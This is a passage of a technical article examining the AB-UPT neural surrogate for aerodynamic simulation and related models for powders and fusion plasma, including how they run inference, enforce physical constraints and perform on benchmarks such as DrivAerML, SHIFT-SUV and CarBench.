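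### Predicting 140 million cells on one GPU

Because query points don't affect one another, AB-UPT can process them in any order and in portions of any size. This is called chunked inference, and a program can carry it out as follows:

1. It encodes the shape and sends the anchors through all twelve blocks, storing their keys and values from each block.
2. It loads a chunk of query points, for example one million.
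3. It sends the chunk through the blocks, where the points draw on the stored keys and values.
4. It moves the predictions to ordinary memory or to disk, clears the chunk from the GPU and loads the next one.

The stored keys and values take up little memory. In each of its 12 blocks, each branch stores a key and a value, of 192 numbers each, for each of 16,384 anchors. That makes 75 million numbers per branch. At two bytes per number, both branches together need about 300 megabytes. One million query tokens take another 400 megabytes, plus several times that for intermediate results.

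GPU memory use therefore depends on the size of a chunk, not the size of the mesh. A mesh of 140 million cells needs 140 chunks, and one of a billion cells would need 1,000 chunks of the same size. A larger mesh increases only the running time and the space needed for the results. Several GPUs could also share the chunks, since no chunk depends on the results of another.

The result is the same, apart from rounding, as if the model had processed all the points at once. In a transformer with full attention, each point affects the result at every other point, so splitting the mesh would make the prediction at a point depend on which other points were in its chunk.

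### Predictions without a simulation mesh

Alkin and colleagues' code takes only lists of coordinates as input: points on the shape, the anchors, and any query points. It doesn't need a record of which mesh cells border each other, and the query points don't have to be the centres of cells. An engineer who wants a picture of the wake can request a million points on a plane behind the car without querying the rest of the air.

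Given a shape and a set of anchors, the trained network is a function that assigns a value to every position in space. Researchers call this a neural field. It can return values between the cells of the original mesh, but these values don't contain finer detail than the simulations it was trained on. It would also return a velocity for a point inside the engine block, so the user has to choose sensible points.

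The solver's values exist only at the points of the simulation mesh, so if the anchors come from a CAD surface instead, there is nothing to compare their predictions with. To train the model to predict directly from CAD shapes, Alkin and colleagues therefore added as many query points as there were anchors. The anchors can then come from the CAD file, while the query points lie on the simulation mesh, where the solver's values are known.

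An engineer still needs a surface divided into patches to add up the drag, but a simple division into triangles is enough. Bleeker and colleagues made these triangles from CAD shapes in a few seconds, while the simulation mesh took about an hour. With enough triangles, their drag estimates came close to those on the simulation mesh.

The saving applies only to new designs, because someone still has to mesh every car in the training set to run the solver on it. In the abstract they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Alkin and colleagues write that the model removes the need for meshing "for inference". Repairing the CAD file may also become easier, since a narrow gap between two parts can stop a meshing program but hardly changes a random sample of surface points. However, someone still has to remove interior parts that the air never touches.

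### How AB-UPT developed

The architecture went through three versions in about a year and a half. The Universal Physics Transformer (UPT) of February 2024 compressed a whole flow into a small, fixed number of tokens, moved these forward in time, and used cross-attention to read off the result at any point. The compression made large simulations practical but lost much of the shape. In February 2025, Bleeker and colleagues presented the Geometry-Preserving UPT (GP-UPT), which predicted averaged flows and so dropped the time steps. It also tied each token to a place on the car. It could predict pressure at any point on the surface, but less accurately than a variant that predicted it only at its input points. AB-UPT removed this disadvantage with anchor attention. It appeared as a revision of the same paper under a new title, and the Johannes Kepler University record for Alkin and colleagues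 still shows both titles. This is why Mistral dates AB-UPT to February 2025, four months before Emmi presented it under that name.

Alkin and colleagues also rebuilt UPT into AB-UPT one change at a time. On DrivAerML, the error in surface pressure fell from 12.7% to 3.8%. Most of the improvement came from enlarging the decoder and letting the output points attend to each other, which brought the error down to 4.35%. But the model could then no longer predict at arbitrary points. Anchor attention restored this ability without changing the error.

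### Vorticity without divergence

AB-UPT learns almost everything from examples, but one version has a mathematical rule built in. Vorticity is the curl of the velocity, a combination of the rates at which its components change from place to place:

ω = ∇ × u = (∂u_z/∂y − ∂u_y/∂z, ∂u_x/∂z − ∂u_z/∂x, ∂u_y/∂x − ∂u_x/∂y)

The divergence of a field measures how much more of it leaves a small region than enters. For vorticity it is always zero, because

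∇·ω = ∂/∂x(∂u_z/∂y − ∂u_y/∂z) + ∂/∂y(∂u_x/∂z − ∂u_z/∂x) + ∂/∂z(∂u_y/∂x − ∂u_x/∂y) = 0

Each second derivative appears twice with opposite signs (∂²u_z/∂x∂y, for example, comes from both the first term and the second), and the order of differentiation makes no difference, so the terms cancel. Physically, this means a vortex, like the one trailing from a door mirror, cannot end in mid-air.

The standard AB-UPT predicts vorticity as three separate numbers, with nothing to make its divergence zero. On DrivAerML, the average size of the divergence was 587 per metre per second. In the other version, the network predicts only the velocity, and the program calculates the vorticity as the curl of that velocity. The predicted velocity is a smooth function of the query point's position, so software can differentiate it exactly, with the same technique that computes the adjustments to the parameters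 in training. The divergence of the vorticity is then zero for every car and every set of parameters, and the accuracy of the vorticity hardly changes. Calculating the derivatives adds to the computation.

Physics-informed networks usually rely on a penalty in the training objective instead, for example

Σ ‖prediction − solver‖² + λ Σ (∇·ω)²

where λ sets the importance of the penalty. Training then looks for a compromise between the two sums. If λ is too small, the network largely ignores the rule, and if it is too large, the predictions drift away from the solver's values. Even with a good choice, the violation is only small on average at the points used in training and may be larger on a new shape. But a penalty can express almost any equation, including the full Navier–Stokes equations, whereas a built-in rule requires a formula that satisfies it automatically.

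A built-in rule doesn't make the prediction correct either. If the predicted velocity is wrong, its curl is wrong too, only without divergence.

### Physical laws the model does not enforce

AB-UPT does not enforce conservation of mass, which requires the velocity itself to have zero divergence, ∇·u = 0. Zero divergence of the vorticity does not guarantee this. For example, if the velocity is u = (x, y, z), air streams away from one point in all directions. The curl is zero everywhere, so the vorticity has zero divergence, but the divergence of the velocity is 3, which means that air appears out of nothing. The network has learned from simulations that conserve mass, so its errors are likely to be much smaller than this, but they are not guaranteed to be zero.

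A similar construction could guarantee conservation of mass. The network would predict an auxiliary field, and the velocity would be the curl of that field, which always has zero divergence. Calculating the vorticity would require second derivatives of the auxiliary field, which take more computation.

Conservation of momentum, the longer of the two Navier–Stokes equations, would be harder to build into the model. AB-UPT predicts the flow averaged over time, and averaged velocity and pressure satisfy the equation only if it includes an extra term, the Reynolds stress, to account for the fluctuations. AB-UPT doesn't predict that term, so its output isn't even enough to check the equation.

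The model also has no built-in rule for the boundary between car and air. Air that touches the body should move with it, and the friction on the surface should equal the viscosity times the rate at which the speed rises with distance from the wall. In AB-UPT, the surface branch predicts the friction and the volume branch predicts the speed, so the two can be inconsistent. Both branches predict pressure, and their values can also differ.

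An engineer can calculate drag by adding up the forces on the surface or by working out how much momentum the air has lost by the time it reaches the wake. In a well-converged simulation, the two results nearly agree. AB-UPT does not guarantee this agreement, and a large difference would suggest that at least one of the predicted fields is wrong.

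## How accurate and how fast are the aerodynamic predictions?

For new cars that resemble its training examples, AB-UPT predicts drag in seconds, to within about 1% of the solver's value on average. It is less accurate for vortices in the air and for designs that were rare in training. Most of the evidence comes from Emmi's researchers, who tested the model on public collections of simulations. A group from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute also tested it, with a less clear-cut result.

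### Fifty unseen versions of one saloon

Alkin and colleagues randomly chose 400 DrivAerML cars for training, 34 for checking the model during development and 50 for the final test. All the cars are versions of the same saloon, so most test cars are probably very similar to cars in the training set. *GeoTransolver* (2025), which presents a competing model, describes a harder split of the same collection that excludes some of the cars with the lowest and highest drag from training.

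The main measure of accuracy is the relative L2 error:

e = √( Σ_i (ŷ_i − y_i)² / Σ_i y_i² )

Here y_i is the solver's value at point i and ŷ_i is the prediction. A perfect model scores 0%, and a model that predicted zero everywhere would score 100%. Because the formula squares the errors, a few very bad points can dominate the result. Alkin and colleagues report these errors on the 50 test cars:

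| Model | Surface pressure | Air velocity | Vorticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 23.3% | 28.1% | 880% |
| OFormer | 4.5% | 6.6% | 60% |
| Transolver | 4.8% | 6.8% | 38% |
| Plain transformer | 4.4% | 6.2% | 48% |
| AB-UPT | 3.8% | 5.9% | 35% |

PointNet is an older network for sets of points, and its vorticity predictions are far worse than predicting zero vorticity everywhere. OFormer is a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation. AB-UPT comes first in every column, but its lead over the plain transformer is modest, with 12% less error in surface pressure and about 5% less in velocity. On ShapeNet-Car, a collection of much coarser simulations, the two have nearly the same surface pressure error, at 4.81% and 4.86%. They differ more in speed, as the plain transformer needed 163 seconds for a full mesh from AhmedML, the collection of car-like blocks, while AB-UPT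 needed 1.5 seconds.

A minority of points causes much of the 35% error in vorticity. In a separate set of training runs, the L2 error was 33%, while the relative L1 error, which adds up the errors without squaring them, was 16%. Vorticity is strongest in thin layers of air, so if the model puts such a layer slightly in the wrong place, the error there is very large.

For drag and lift, Alkin and colleagues predicted pressure and friction in all 9 million or so surface cells of each car and added up the forces. They compared the resulting coefficients with the solver's using the coefficient of determination:

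R² = 1 − Σ_k (Ĉ_k − C_k)² / Σ_k (C_k − C̄)²

Here k runs over the test cars, C_k is the solver's coefficient, Ĉ_k is the predicted one, and C̄ is the average of the solver's coefficients. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and predicting the average for every car gives 0. Alkin and colleagues report a high R² for both coefficients and call the accuracy near-perfect.

How useful an R² of 0.99 is to an engineer depends on how much drag varies among the test cars. If their drag coefficients have a standard deviation of 20 drag counts, the typical error is √(1 − 0.99) × 20 = 2 counts. That is accurate enough to rank most of the cars correctly, but not to choose between two designs one count apart.

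### Ten seconds or two minutes?

Alkin and colleagues trained each model of this size in less than ten hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. They write that a trained model predicts the fields "within seconds", which may slightly understate the time for the largest meshes. Predicting the 151 million surface and volume points of a DrivAerML car would take about 10 seconds at the speed they measured on AhmedML, but nearly two minutes at the speed Emmi's researchers later measured on a collection of SUVs. Differences in hardware settings or how the programs handled the output might explain the gap, but neither paper discusses it.

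Depending on which figure is used, AB-UPT on a single GPU would be about 1,400 to 14,000 times faster than the solver, which takes 40 hours. An engineer who only wants the drag can predict just the 9 million surface cells, without the surrounding air, in a few seconds.

### Starting from the CAD shape alone

In the tests above, the anchors came from the simulation mesh. Alkin and colleagues also tested the version trained to work from CAD shapes, with anchors distributed uniformly in the air.

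| Anchors | Surface pressure | Air velocity | Vorticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the simulation mesh | 3.8% | 5.9% | 35% |
| Without the simulation mesh | 4.1% | 6.6% | 77% |

The CAD version loses fairly little accuracy on pressure and velocity, as the paper says, but its vorticity error more than doubles. Near the car and in its wake, uniform anchors are too sparse to capture the thin layers with high vorticity. The CAD version is therefore well suited to comparing the drag of many shapes, which depends mostly on surface pressure, but not to studying the vortices behind a mirror.

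### What an error of 0.0064% means

In October 2025 Emmi's researchers published tests on two more collections of simulations, both from the simulation company Luminary Cloud. SHIFT-SUV contains 3,992 simulations of a generic SUV with either an estate rear or a fastback rear, in which the roof slopes down to the tail. Luminary varied ten dimensions, such as the ride height and the angle of the windscreen, and chose the ranges with advice from Honda. Luminary ran the simulations with a form of hybrid RANS-LES on about 45 million cells.

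Half of these simulations are of cars at a quarter of their real size. For the main test, the researchers used only the 1,996 or so full-size ones, at 30 m/s. They split them at random, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the test, which leaves about 200 test cars. *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* gives the average size of the errors, here for the estates:

| Model | Training on one H100 (hours) | Surface pressure (Pa) | Pressure in the air (Pa) | Velocity (m/s) |
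|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoMINO | 35 | 42.9 | 682 | 1.53 |
| Transolver | 9.5 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| Plain transformer | 16.5 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 0.22 |
| AB-UPT | 13.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 0.21 |
| Larger AB-UPT | 22.3 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 0.19 |

The same paper gives the larger model's relative L1 error in surface pressure as 0.0064%. This sounds several hundred times better than the 3.8% on DrivAerML, but most of the difference comes from the number in the denominator. The relative L1 error is the average error divided by the average size of the solver's values, so the two published figures reveal what that average was:

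6.47 / 0.000064 ≈ 101,000

Normal air pressure at sea level is 101,325 pascals, so the errors must be in pascals, and the solver's values apparently include the pressure of the surrounding air. The car changes the pressure on most of its surface by at most a few hundred pascals. A useless model that predicted normal air pressure everywhere would therefore also have a tiny relative error, 0.15% if the true values differed from normal by 150 pascals on average.

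A better yardstick is the dynamic pressure, which is how much the pressure rises at the nose, where the oncoming air comes to a stop:

q = ½ρv² = ½ × 1.204 × 30² ≈ 542 Pa

The results are good but not extraordinary. The average error of 6.47 pascals is 1.2% of the dynamic pressure. The paper also gives a relative L2 error of 0.0142%, or about 14 pascals, which is 2.6% of the dynamic pressure.

The 3.8% error on DrivAerML must exclude the surrounding pressure, because including it would make that figure tiny too. Comparing the two datasets requires knowing how far the surface pressure on the SUVs typically differs from the surrounding pressure. If the root-mean-square difference is 200 pascals, a plausible but unpublished value, the relative L2 error on SHIFT-SUV is about 7%. The errors for velocity (2.3%) and friction (5%) don't have this problem, because the surrounding air adds no large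 constant to velocity or friction.

The comparison with DoMINO, a network from Nvidia, is questionable. DoMINO's average error for pressure in the air is 682 pascals, more than the entire dynamic pressure. Predicting normal air pressure everywhere would have been far more accurate, so something probably went wrong when the researchers trained DoMINO on this data. The comparisons with Transolver and the plain transformer are more informative. Based on medians over five training runs, AB-UPT's surface pressure error is 8% lower than Transolver's and 4% lower than the plain transformer's.

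### Drag, lift and the estates with unusual lift

Emmi AI's *AB-UPT Sets New Benchmarks Across Major CFD Datasets* (2025) reports an average drag error below 1% on SHIFT-SUV. For a car with a drag coefficient of 0.25, 1% is 2.5 drag counts. The predicted drag can be more accurate than the predicted pressure at a typical point because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when the program adds up the forces.

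The company's post gives a training time of 13.5 hours next to this result, but the researchers calculated the forces with the larger model, which took 22.3 hours to train. The company also promises predictions for a full vehicle in under 34 seconds. Nearly all of that time is spent on the 45 million points in the air, and the 3 million surface points that determine the drag take only 2.1 seconds.

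The largest force errors were in the lift of the estate cars. Air pushes most of them down with more than 200 newtons, but a few test cars had a smaller downward force, and some had an upward force of up to 100 newtons. The random split had left few such cars in the training set. Emmi's researchers expect more simulations of these designs to reduce the errors. That is likely, but an engineer would have to know in advance which designs are missing.

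Adding training data from a related type of car improved accuracy. With the same number of training steps, a model trained on both estates and fastbacks had a 10% lower surface pressure error on estates than one trained on estates alone. For fastbacks, the error was 8% lower. The model did not need the car type as an input.

Training became unstable when the researchers added the quarter-size cars, even though they gave the model the scale as an extra input. The problem disappeared when they trained separate models on the full-size and quarter-size cars. They suspect that the two sizes behave so differently that they pull the network's parameters in opposite directions. If so, a manufacturer whose archive mixes full-size simulations with simulations of wind-tunnel models may need a separate network for each.

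### An airliner at two speeds

SHIFT-Wing contains 1,698 RANS simulations of the wing and fuselage of a generic airliner, NASA's Common Research Model. Luminary varied seven dimensions of the shape, such as the sweep and twist of the wing, and tilted the aircraft by 0 to 4 degrees relative to the airflow. The aircraft flies at Mach 0.5, or half the speed of sound, in 1,138 simulations and at Mach 0.85 in the other 560. At Mach 0.85, shocks form on the wing, which are very thin regions where the pressure jumps.

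Emmi's researchers trained a separate model for each speed, which took about 25 hours per model. The average error in surface pressure was 5.2 pascals at Mach 0.5 and 17.7 at Mach 0.85. The paper's relative errors, 0.022% and 0.079%, again seem to include the surrounding pressure. Dividing as before gives roughly 23,000 pascals, about the air pressure at 11 km, where airliners cruise. In terms of the Mach number M and the surrounding pressure p, the dynamic pressure is

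q = ½γpM²

where γ is 1.4 for air. This gives about 4,000 pascals at Mach 0.5 and 11,600 at Mach 0.85, so the errors are 0.13% and 0.15% of the dynamic pressure. By this measure the model is about eight or nine times as accurate on the airliner as on the SUVs, probably because the flow stays attached to most of a smooth wing but breaks up into eddies behind a car.

Friction predictions are much less accurate, with relative errors of 12.5% and 13.3%. The cause may be noise in the solver's friction values that no network could predict. At Mach 0.5, the friction errors of all four types of model are within about 2% of one another, even though DoMINO's surface pressure error is 37 times AB-UPT's. That pressure comparison uses an AB-UPT model trained for the same number of steps as Transolver and the plain transformer.

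The predicted forces match the solver's very closely, with an R² of 1.00 and a largest error of 2%. R² is a weak test here because tilting a wing by 4 degrees changes its lift a great deal, whatever its exact shape, so a model can score well largely by learning the effect of the angle. The largest error is a better guide to how well the model could compare two wings at the same angle.

The researchers also trained models on fewer of the Mach 0.85 simulations. The errors in lift grew steadily as the number fell, but the predictions were still good with 56 simulations instead of 448. This is encouraging for companies with small archives, at least when their designs vary as little as these wings do. Combining the two speeds in one model brought no benefit.

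The mesh matters even more here than it does for cars. Luminary's solver refines its mesh as it runs, adding cells where it finds a shock. A model given points from the finished mesh therefore gets a hint about where the shocks are, which it would not have for a new wing. When the researchers gave the trained model an evenly spaced surface mesh, its force predictions became much worse. They then trained a version on evenly spaced anchors from the start, and it predicted the forces well. This version calculates drag and lift from 200,000 surface points in 0.6 seconds.

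### An outside check on 1,154 cars

*CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models on DrivAerNet++, which contains 8,150 RANS simulations. The simulated cars come from eight basic designs and include fastbacks, estates and notchbacks (saloons with a distinct boot). *CarBench* used 5,819 cars for training and 1,154 for testing, about 23 times as many test cars as in the DrivAerML test. It evaluated only predictions of surface pressure, not drag, lift or the airflow around the car.

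AB-UPT came first, with a relative L2 error of 13.6%. It beat the runner-up, an enlarged Transolver, on 89% of the test cars. But the version in the ranking was a trained network that Emmi's researchers had supplied. When Elrefaie and colleagues trained AB-UPT themselves, following Emmi's recipe as closely as they could, it fell behind two versions of Transolver:

| Model | Relative L2 error | Average error (m²/s²) |
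|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT, trained by Emmi | 13.6% | 10.8 |
| Transolver, enlarged | 14.6% | 12.2 |
| Transolver | 15.0% | 12.8 |
| AB-UPT, retrained | 15.4% | 12.6 |
| Transolver++ | 15.7% | 13.7 |
| TripNet | 16.2% | 13.5 |
| PointNet | 38.0% | 31.1 |

The average error has an unusual unit because the pressure is divided by the density of the air. The retrained AB-UPT still has a slightly lower average error than the standard Transolver.

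Elrefaie and colleagues don't explain why their retrained version was worse. Chance seems unlikely, because its mean squared error was 8% higher than that of Emmi's version, while two runs of the same Transolver configuration differed by only 2%. An undocumented detail of the training is a more likely reason. Training also affects the competitors' results. When the researchers trained most of the models with one common set of settings, the standard Transolver's error rose from 15.0% to 15.6%. *CarBench* therefore confirms that AB-UPT is among the best models, but it is weaker evidence that AB-UPT's design is better than Transolver's.

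The errors are much larger than on DrivAerML, probably in part because the cars are more varied. A few extreme points also add a lot to the error. Leaving out the worst 0.01% of surface points lowered one Transolver model's mean squared error by 16%. Emmi's AB-UPT was within about 6% of the solver's value at half of all points.

The benchmark also supports one of the main arguments for AB-UPT's design, that it can predict every point on a car's surface directly. On a sample of 61 cars, its error was 13.1% at 10,000 surface points. Estimating the rest of the surface by interpolation raised the error to 26.9%, while predicting every point directly raised it only to 13.5%. Transolver also kept its accuracy when the researchers processed the surface in batches of 10,000 points, which took one or two seconds per car, though AB-UPT's method is more convenient.

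### Unfamiliar types of car

Elrefaie and colleagues also left out whole body types during training. They tested only Transolver and Transolver++ this way, so the results show what can happen to models of this kind, but not how AB-UPT would perform.

| Body types in training | Training cars | Tested on | Transolver's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estates and fastbacks | 5,374 | Notchbacks | 17% |
| Fastbacks and notchbacks | 5,388 | Estates | 24% |
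| Estates and notchbacks | 2,231 | Fastbacks | 49% |

Transolver's error was 15% when all three body types were in the training data. It predicted unfamiliar notchbacks well but failed on unfamiliar fastbacks. The training set without fastbacks was also less than half the size of the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar shape from the effect of less data. Every simulation in the collection uses the same flow conditions, so these results don't show how accurate the models would be in a crosswind.

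Error can increase even more on a different collection, because the solver and the mesh may change along with the cars. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (2026), DoMINO's error was 0.19 on its training collection and 0.79 on DrivAerNet++ without further training. A manufacturer should therefore expect to train such a model on its own simulations, even if a published version does well on public data.

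### Has anything overtaken AB-UPT?

In October 2025 Emmi claimed the top result on all major public CFD datasets. It probably lost the lead within months, because *Transolver-3*, a paper from February 2026, reports the best results on three industrial benchmarks that cover cars and aircraft, with meshes of more than 160 million cells.

The new version of Transolver removes the original's memory limit. It trains on random subsets of a mesh, usually between 100,000 and a million cells. To make a prediction, it processes the full mesh in portions and condenses it into a small set of stored tokens, which it then uses to predict the fields in every cell. Unlike AB-UPT's anchors, these tokens contain information from every cell.

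In *Physics Transformer*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also claim the best accuracy, on problems ranging from simple two-dimensional flows to industrial car simulations. Their model divides the points into patches of close neighbours and summarises each patch in several tokens. They argue that Transolver blurs fine detail because it summarises the whole flow at once. Like AB-UPT, their model can predict the fields at any point without first processing the full mesh.

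AB-UPT was thus probably no longer the most accurate published model when Mistral agreed to buy Emmi in May 2026. This may matter little to a manufacturer, since the leading models' errors often differ by only 5 to 20%, and *CarBench* found a 13% difference between two training runs of AB-UPT itself.

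## Do the same methods work for powders, plasma and transonic flight?

In its launch post, Mistral claims that one class of model, "retrained or fine-tuned on the relevant physics", works for all 21 applications it names. Retraining starts from random parameters, so only the model's design carries over and the customer has to supply a full set of simulations. Fine-tuning may require only a few simulations because the model keeps what it learned elsewhere.

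The seven papers that Mistral lists as the basis of its physics AI cover wings flying near the speed of sound, industrial powders and fusion plasma, as well as cars.

### Wings near the speed of sound

An airliner cruises slightly below the speed of sound, but the air speeds up over the wing and exceeds the speed of sound in places. Where the air slows down again, a shock can form. Neural networks tend to turn the shock's sudden jump in pressure into a gradual rise or put it in slightly the wrong place. Wassing, Langer and Bekemeyer (2025) explain in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Inviscid Transonic Flows around an Airfoil* that physics-informed networks had worked for slower flow around a wing section but failed near the speed of sound because of shocks.

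If a network reproduces a shock perfectly but places it too far back by 1% of the wing's front-to-back width, the error equals the full jump across the shock within that strip and is zero elsewhere. The average error is 1% of the jump, and the root-mean-square error is √0.01, or 10%. Zafar (2026) points out in *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations of Wing and Aircraft* that overall scores can hide such local errors.

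For *Going with the Speed of Sound* (2025), Paischer, Cotteleer and colleagues ran 29,727 RANS simulations of wings without a fuselage. They varied the airspeed, the angle of attack (the wing's tilt against the airflow) and four dimensions of the wing's shape. Each simulation took four CPU hours, according to Emmi AI's *NeuralWing* demonstration page. If that means hours on one core, the whole collection took about as much computing as two DrivAerML car simulations.

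AB-UPT needed little change. The researchers gave it the airspeed and the angle of attack as extra inputs and trained it on 25,727 wings. They report these relative L2 errors, each for 1,000 test wings:

| Test wings | Surface pressure | Friction | Air velocity | Vorticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the middle of the parameter range | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Chosen at random | 0.6% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
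| From the edge of the range | 0.8% | 5.7% | 5.1% | 11.6% |

A plain transformer and Transolver do about equally well on everything except vorticity, where the transformer's error at the edge of the range is 12.5% and Transolver's is 14.2%.

The pressure error is probably again a percentage of a total that includes the surrounding air pressure. At sea level, 0.6% would be about 600 pascals, or 2% of the dynamic pressure at 225 m/s. *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (Zhou, Farimani and colleagues, 2026), which reused the data, gives airspeeds of 150 to 300 m/s, so many of the slower cases probably have no strong shock. An engineer can't tell from these averages how precisely the model locates a shock.

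The solver's friction values contained streaks that Paischer and colleagues traced to numerical errors. AB-UPT predicted a smooth field without the streaks, which the researchers attribute to neural networks' tendency toward smooth patterns. That tendency helps here, but it could also smooth out a real shock wave.

The predicted forces were very accurate even at the edge of the training range, with an R² of 1.0 for lift and 0.998 for drag. Another 248 simulations of a single wing went far outside that range, with angles of attack up to 30 degrees and wings swept back by up to 70 degrees, and R² fell to 0.91 for lift and 0.80 for drag. The solver's own values are also less reliable at steep angles, where the flow separates from the wing.

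AB-UPT takes 100 milliseconds to make predictions for the surface of a wing and one second for the surrounding air. The researchers used this speed to search for the wing with the most lift per unit of drag. In two minutes they found one with a ratio of 18.43, compared with 18.12 for the best wing in their data, but they checked the result against similar wings in the training data rather than with a new simulation. Two of the three search methods also ended with the longest and narrowest wing that the limits on shape appear to allow, and aerodynamicists have known for about a century that such wings are efficient.

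### Grains in a hopper

Engineers simulate grains and powders with the discrete element method (DEM), which follows every grain i using Newton's second law:

m_i dv_i/dt = F_gravity + F_contact + F_fluid

The method treats a contact between two grains as a stiff spring with a damper. Collisions are so short that the solver needs time steps of microseconds. In *NeuralDEM*, Alkin, Kronlachner and colleagues (2024) used it to simulate 250,000 grains in a hopper, a container that narrows towards an outlet at the bottom. Simulating 40 seconds took 4 million steps and three hours on 16 processor cores.

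A network can't predict each grain's path precisely enough, since small errors would soon push grains into one another. NeuralDEM therefore predicts fields that describe whether each position in the hopper is still occupied, where the material there came from, and how long it will stay in the hopper. Engineers can use these fields to work out how fast the hopper drains and how much material gets stuck, which is usually what they want to know.

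The researchers trained the model on 800 simulations with different outlet slopes and grain friction. On 100 others, it was off by 0.19 seconds on average for the drainage time and by 0.41 percentage points for the share of material left behind.

DEM also needs a value for the friction between individual grains. This is hard to measure, so engineers adjust it until the simulation matches a test on the bulk material. NeuralDEM can skip this tedious step by using the bulk measurement directly, from an instrument called a shear cell, although the drainage error then rises to 0.40 seconds. Alkin and colleagues simulated the shear cell as well, so they haven't yet shown that this works for a real powder.

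A prediction takes 1.4 seconds on one GPU, about 7,700 times faster than the solver. On the same 16 cores as the solver, it takes 41 seconds, about 260 times faster. The 260-fold figure better measures what the method contributes because the hardware is the same, though part of the speedup comes from predicting fewer points than there are grains.

The hopper model takes time as an input, alongside settings such as the slope of the outlet, and can predict the state at 30 seconds without stepping through the earlier moments. This works because the grains move slowly and predictably, so the settings determine the state at every later moment.

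### When a model feeds on its own predictions

For less orderly systems, a model usually predicts the state a moment later, takes that prediction as its new input and repeats. Any error in one step becomes part of the input to the next. If the network adds an error of at most ε per step, and each step multiplies existing errors by at most L, the error after n steps is at most

e_n ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

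If each step adds an error of 0.1%, the total error after 100 steps is at most 2% when L is 0.95, 10% when L is 1, and 261% when L is 1.05. An error as large as 261% could make the prediction worthless.

Turbulent flows are chaotic, so small differences keep growing. Two runs of the same solver drift apart if the grains start in slightly different places. A surrogate therefore can't reproduce a particular trajectory for long, and the realistic goal is to get the averages right. Even that is difficult, because the network was trained on the solver's states but has to work from its own slightly wrong predictions. If these are unlike anything in the training data, later predictions can get worse quickly.

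Alkin and colleagues faced this problem with a fluidised bed, a vessel in which air streams in from below and churns the grains like a boiling liquid. Simulating three seconds of motion with 500,000 grains and 160,000 cells of air took six hours on 64 cores. Their network has one branch for the grains and one for the air, and the two exchange information. A side branch predicts how well the grains mix. It draws on the other two but can't affect them, so its errors don't spread to them. Each step of the network covers 4,000 steps of the DEM solver, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

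The researchers trained the model on 360 three-second sequences, then used it to simulate four new cases for 28 seconds, or 2,800 steps. In their plots, the average air velocity and grain density closely match the solver's. The total amount of material also stays nearly constant, although nothing in the network enforces this. The researchers compare individual snapshots only for the first 0.12 seconds. The model is therefore useful for predicting averages, which is enough for most questions about a reactor, but not for predicting when a particular bubble will burst.

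Simulating three seconds of motion takes 11 seconds on a GPU. This is about 2,000 times faster than the solver but slower than real time, although the paper's title includes the words "real-time simulation". The test was also fairly narrow, as it used a single vessel and varied only the air speed and the grains' starting positions.

Emmi later built a model for injection moulding, another process that changes over time. Its product page, *NeuralMould*, advertises one model for any geometry and material, but Mistral's list contains no paper on it.

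### Heat escaping from a fusion plasma

A fusion reactor uses a magnetic field to keep a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees away from its walls. Turbulence carries heat outwards, and designers need to know how much. Simulating the turbulence means calculating how many particles there are at each position and velocity. The gyrokinetic equation simplifies this by averaging over the particles' fast circling around the magnetic field lines, which leaves three dimensions of space and two of velocity. *GyroSwin* (Paischer, Galletti et al., 2025) used a grid of 32 × 8 × 16 × 85 × 32, or 11 million points, and simplified the plasma by not simulating the electrons separately.

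More detailed simulations can take weeks, according to *5D Neural Surrogates for Nonlinear Gyrokinetic Simulations of Plasma Turbulence* (2025), an earlier version of this work. Designers therefore often use reduced models, which calculate each wave in the plasma separately and estimate their combined effect with a fitted formula. These models leave out zonal flows, bands of plasma that slide past one another and break up eddies.

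GyroSwin has little in common with AB-UPT beyond the use of attention. It divides the regular grid into five-dimensional blocks, applies attention within each block, and then shifts the boundaries so that neighbouring blocks exchange information. This design comes from image recognition. The researchers gave the network the zonal flows as a separate input and trained it to predict the heat flux along with the full state of the plasma.

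They tested it on six simulations with conditions similar to the training data and five with conditions outside that range. The table gives the root-mean-square error in average heat flux, in the simulation's own units:

| Method | Training simulations | Similar conditions | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced model | 48 | 89 | 95 |
| Gaussian process | 48 | 44 | 59 |
| Transolver | 48 | 120 | 125 |
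| GyroSwin | 48 | 47 | 59 |
| GyroSwin, small | 241 | 16 | 17 |
| GyroSwin, large | 241 | 18 | 26 |

Transolver, one of the best models for cars, failed. The turbulence in its predictions died out, and its error of about 120 was what a model would get by predicting no heat flux. A plain transformer did no better. This is the clearest evidence against a broad reading of Mistral's claim, although both models were trained on only 48 simulations and the researchers did not test AB-UPT.

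The table is also less favourable to GyroSwin than the paper's summary. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, estimates the heat flux from a few settings without simulating anything, and it does as well as GyroSwin when given the same data. GyroSwin does much better with 241 simulations, but the comparison doesn't include a Gaussian process with that many.

The earlier version was accurate for single steps but not stable over long runs. With more data, the large GyroSwin remains correlated with the solver for about 110 steps. However, the researchers count steps until the correlation drops to 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, so by then the prediction has almost nothing in common with the particular simulation. The model's averages stay accurate for longer, and its breakdown of heat flux by wave size has a correlation of about 0.9 with the solver's.

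Paischer and colleagues write that errors still accumulate, and suggest generating typical turbulent states directly instead of reaching them step by step. *A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching* (2026) applies this idea using flow matching, a technique many image generators use.

GyroSwin is about 1,000 times faster than the solver. The paper gives operation counts of 4,200 billion and 756 billion for the two, less than a sixfold difference. If both counts cover the same simulated time, most of the speedup comes from how well the network's arithmetic suits a GPU.

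### Designs carry over better than trained weights

Emmi's researchers and their university colleagues used a different network for almost every problem:

| Problem | Network | Parameters | Training simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
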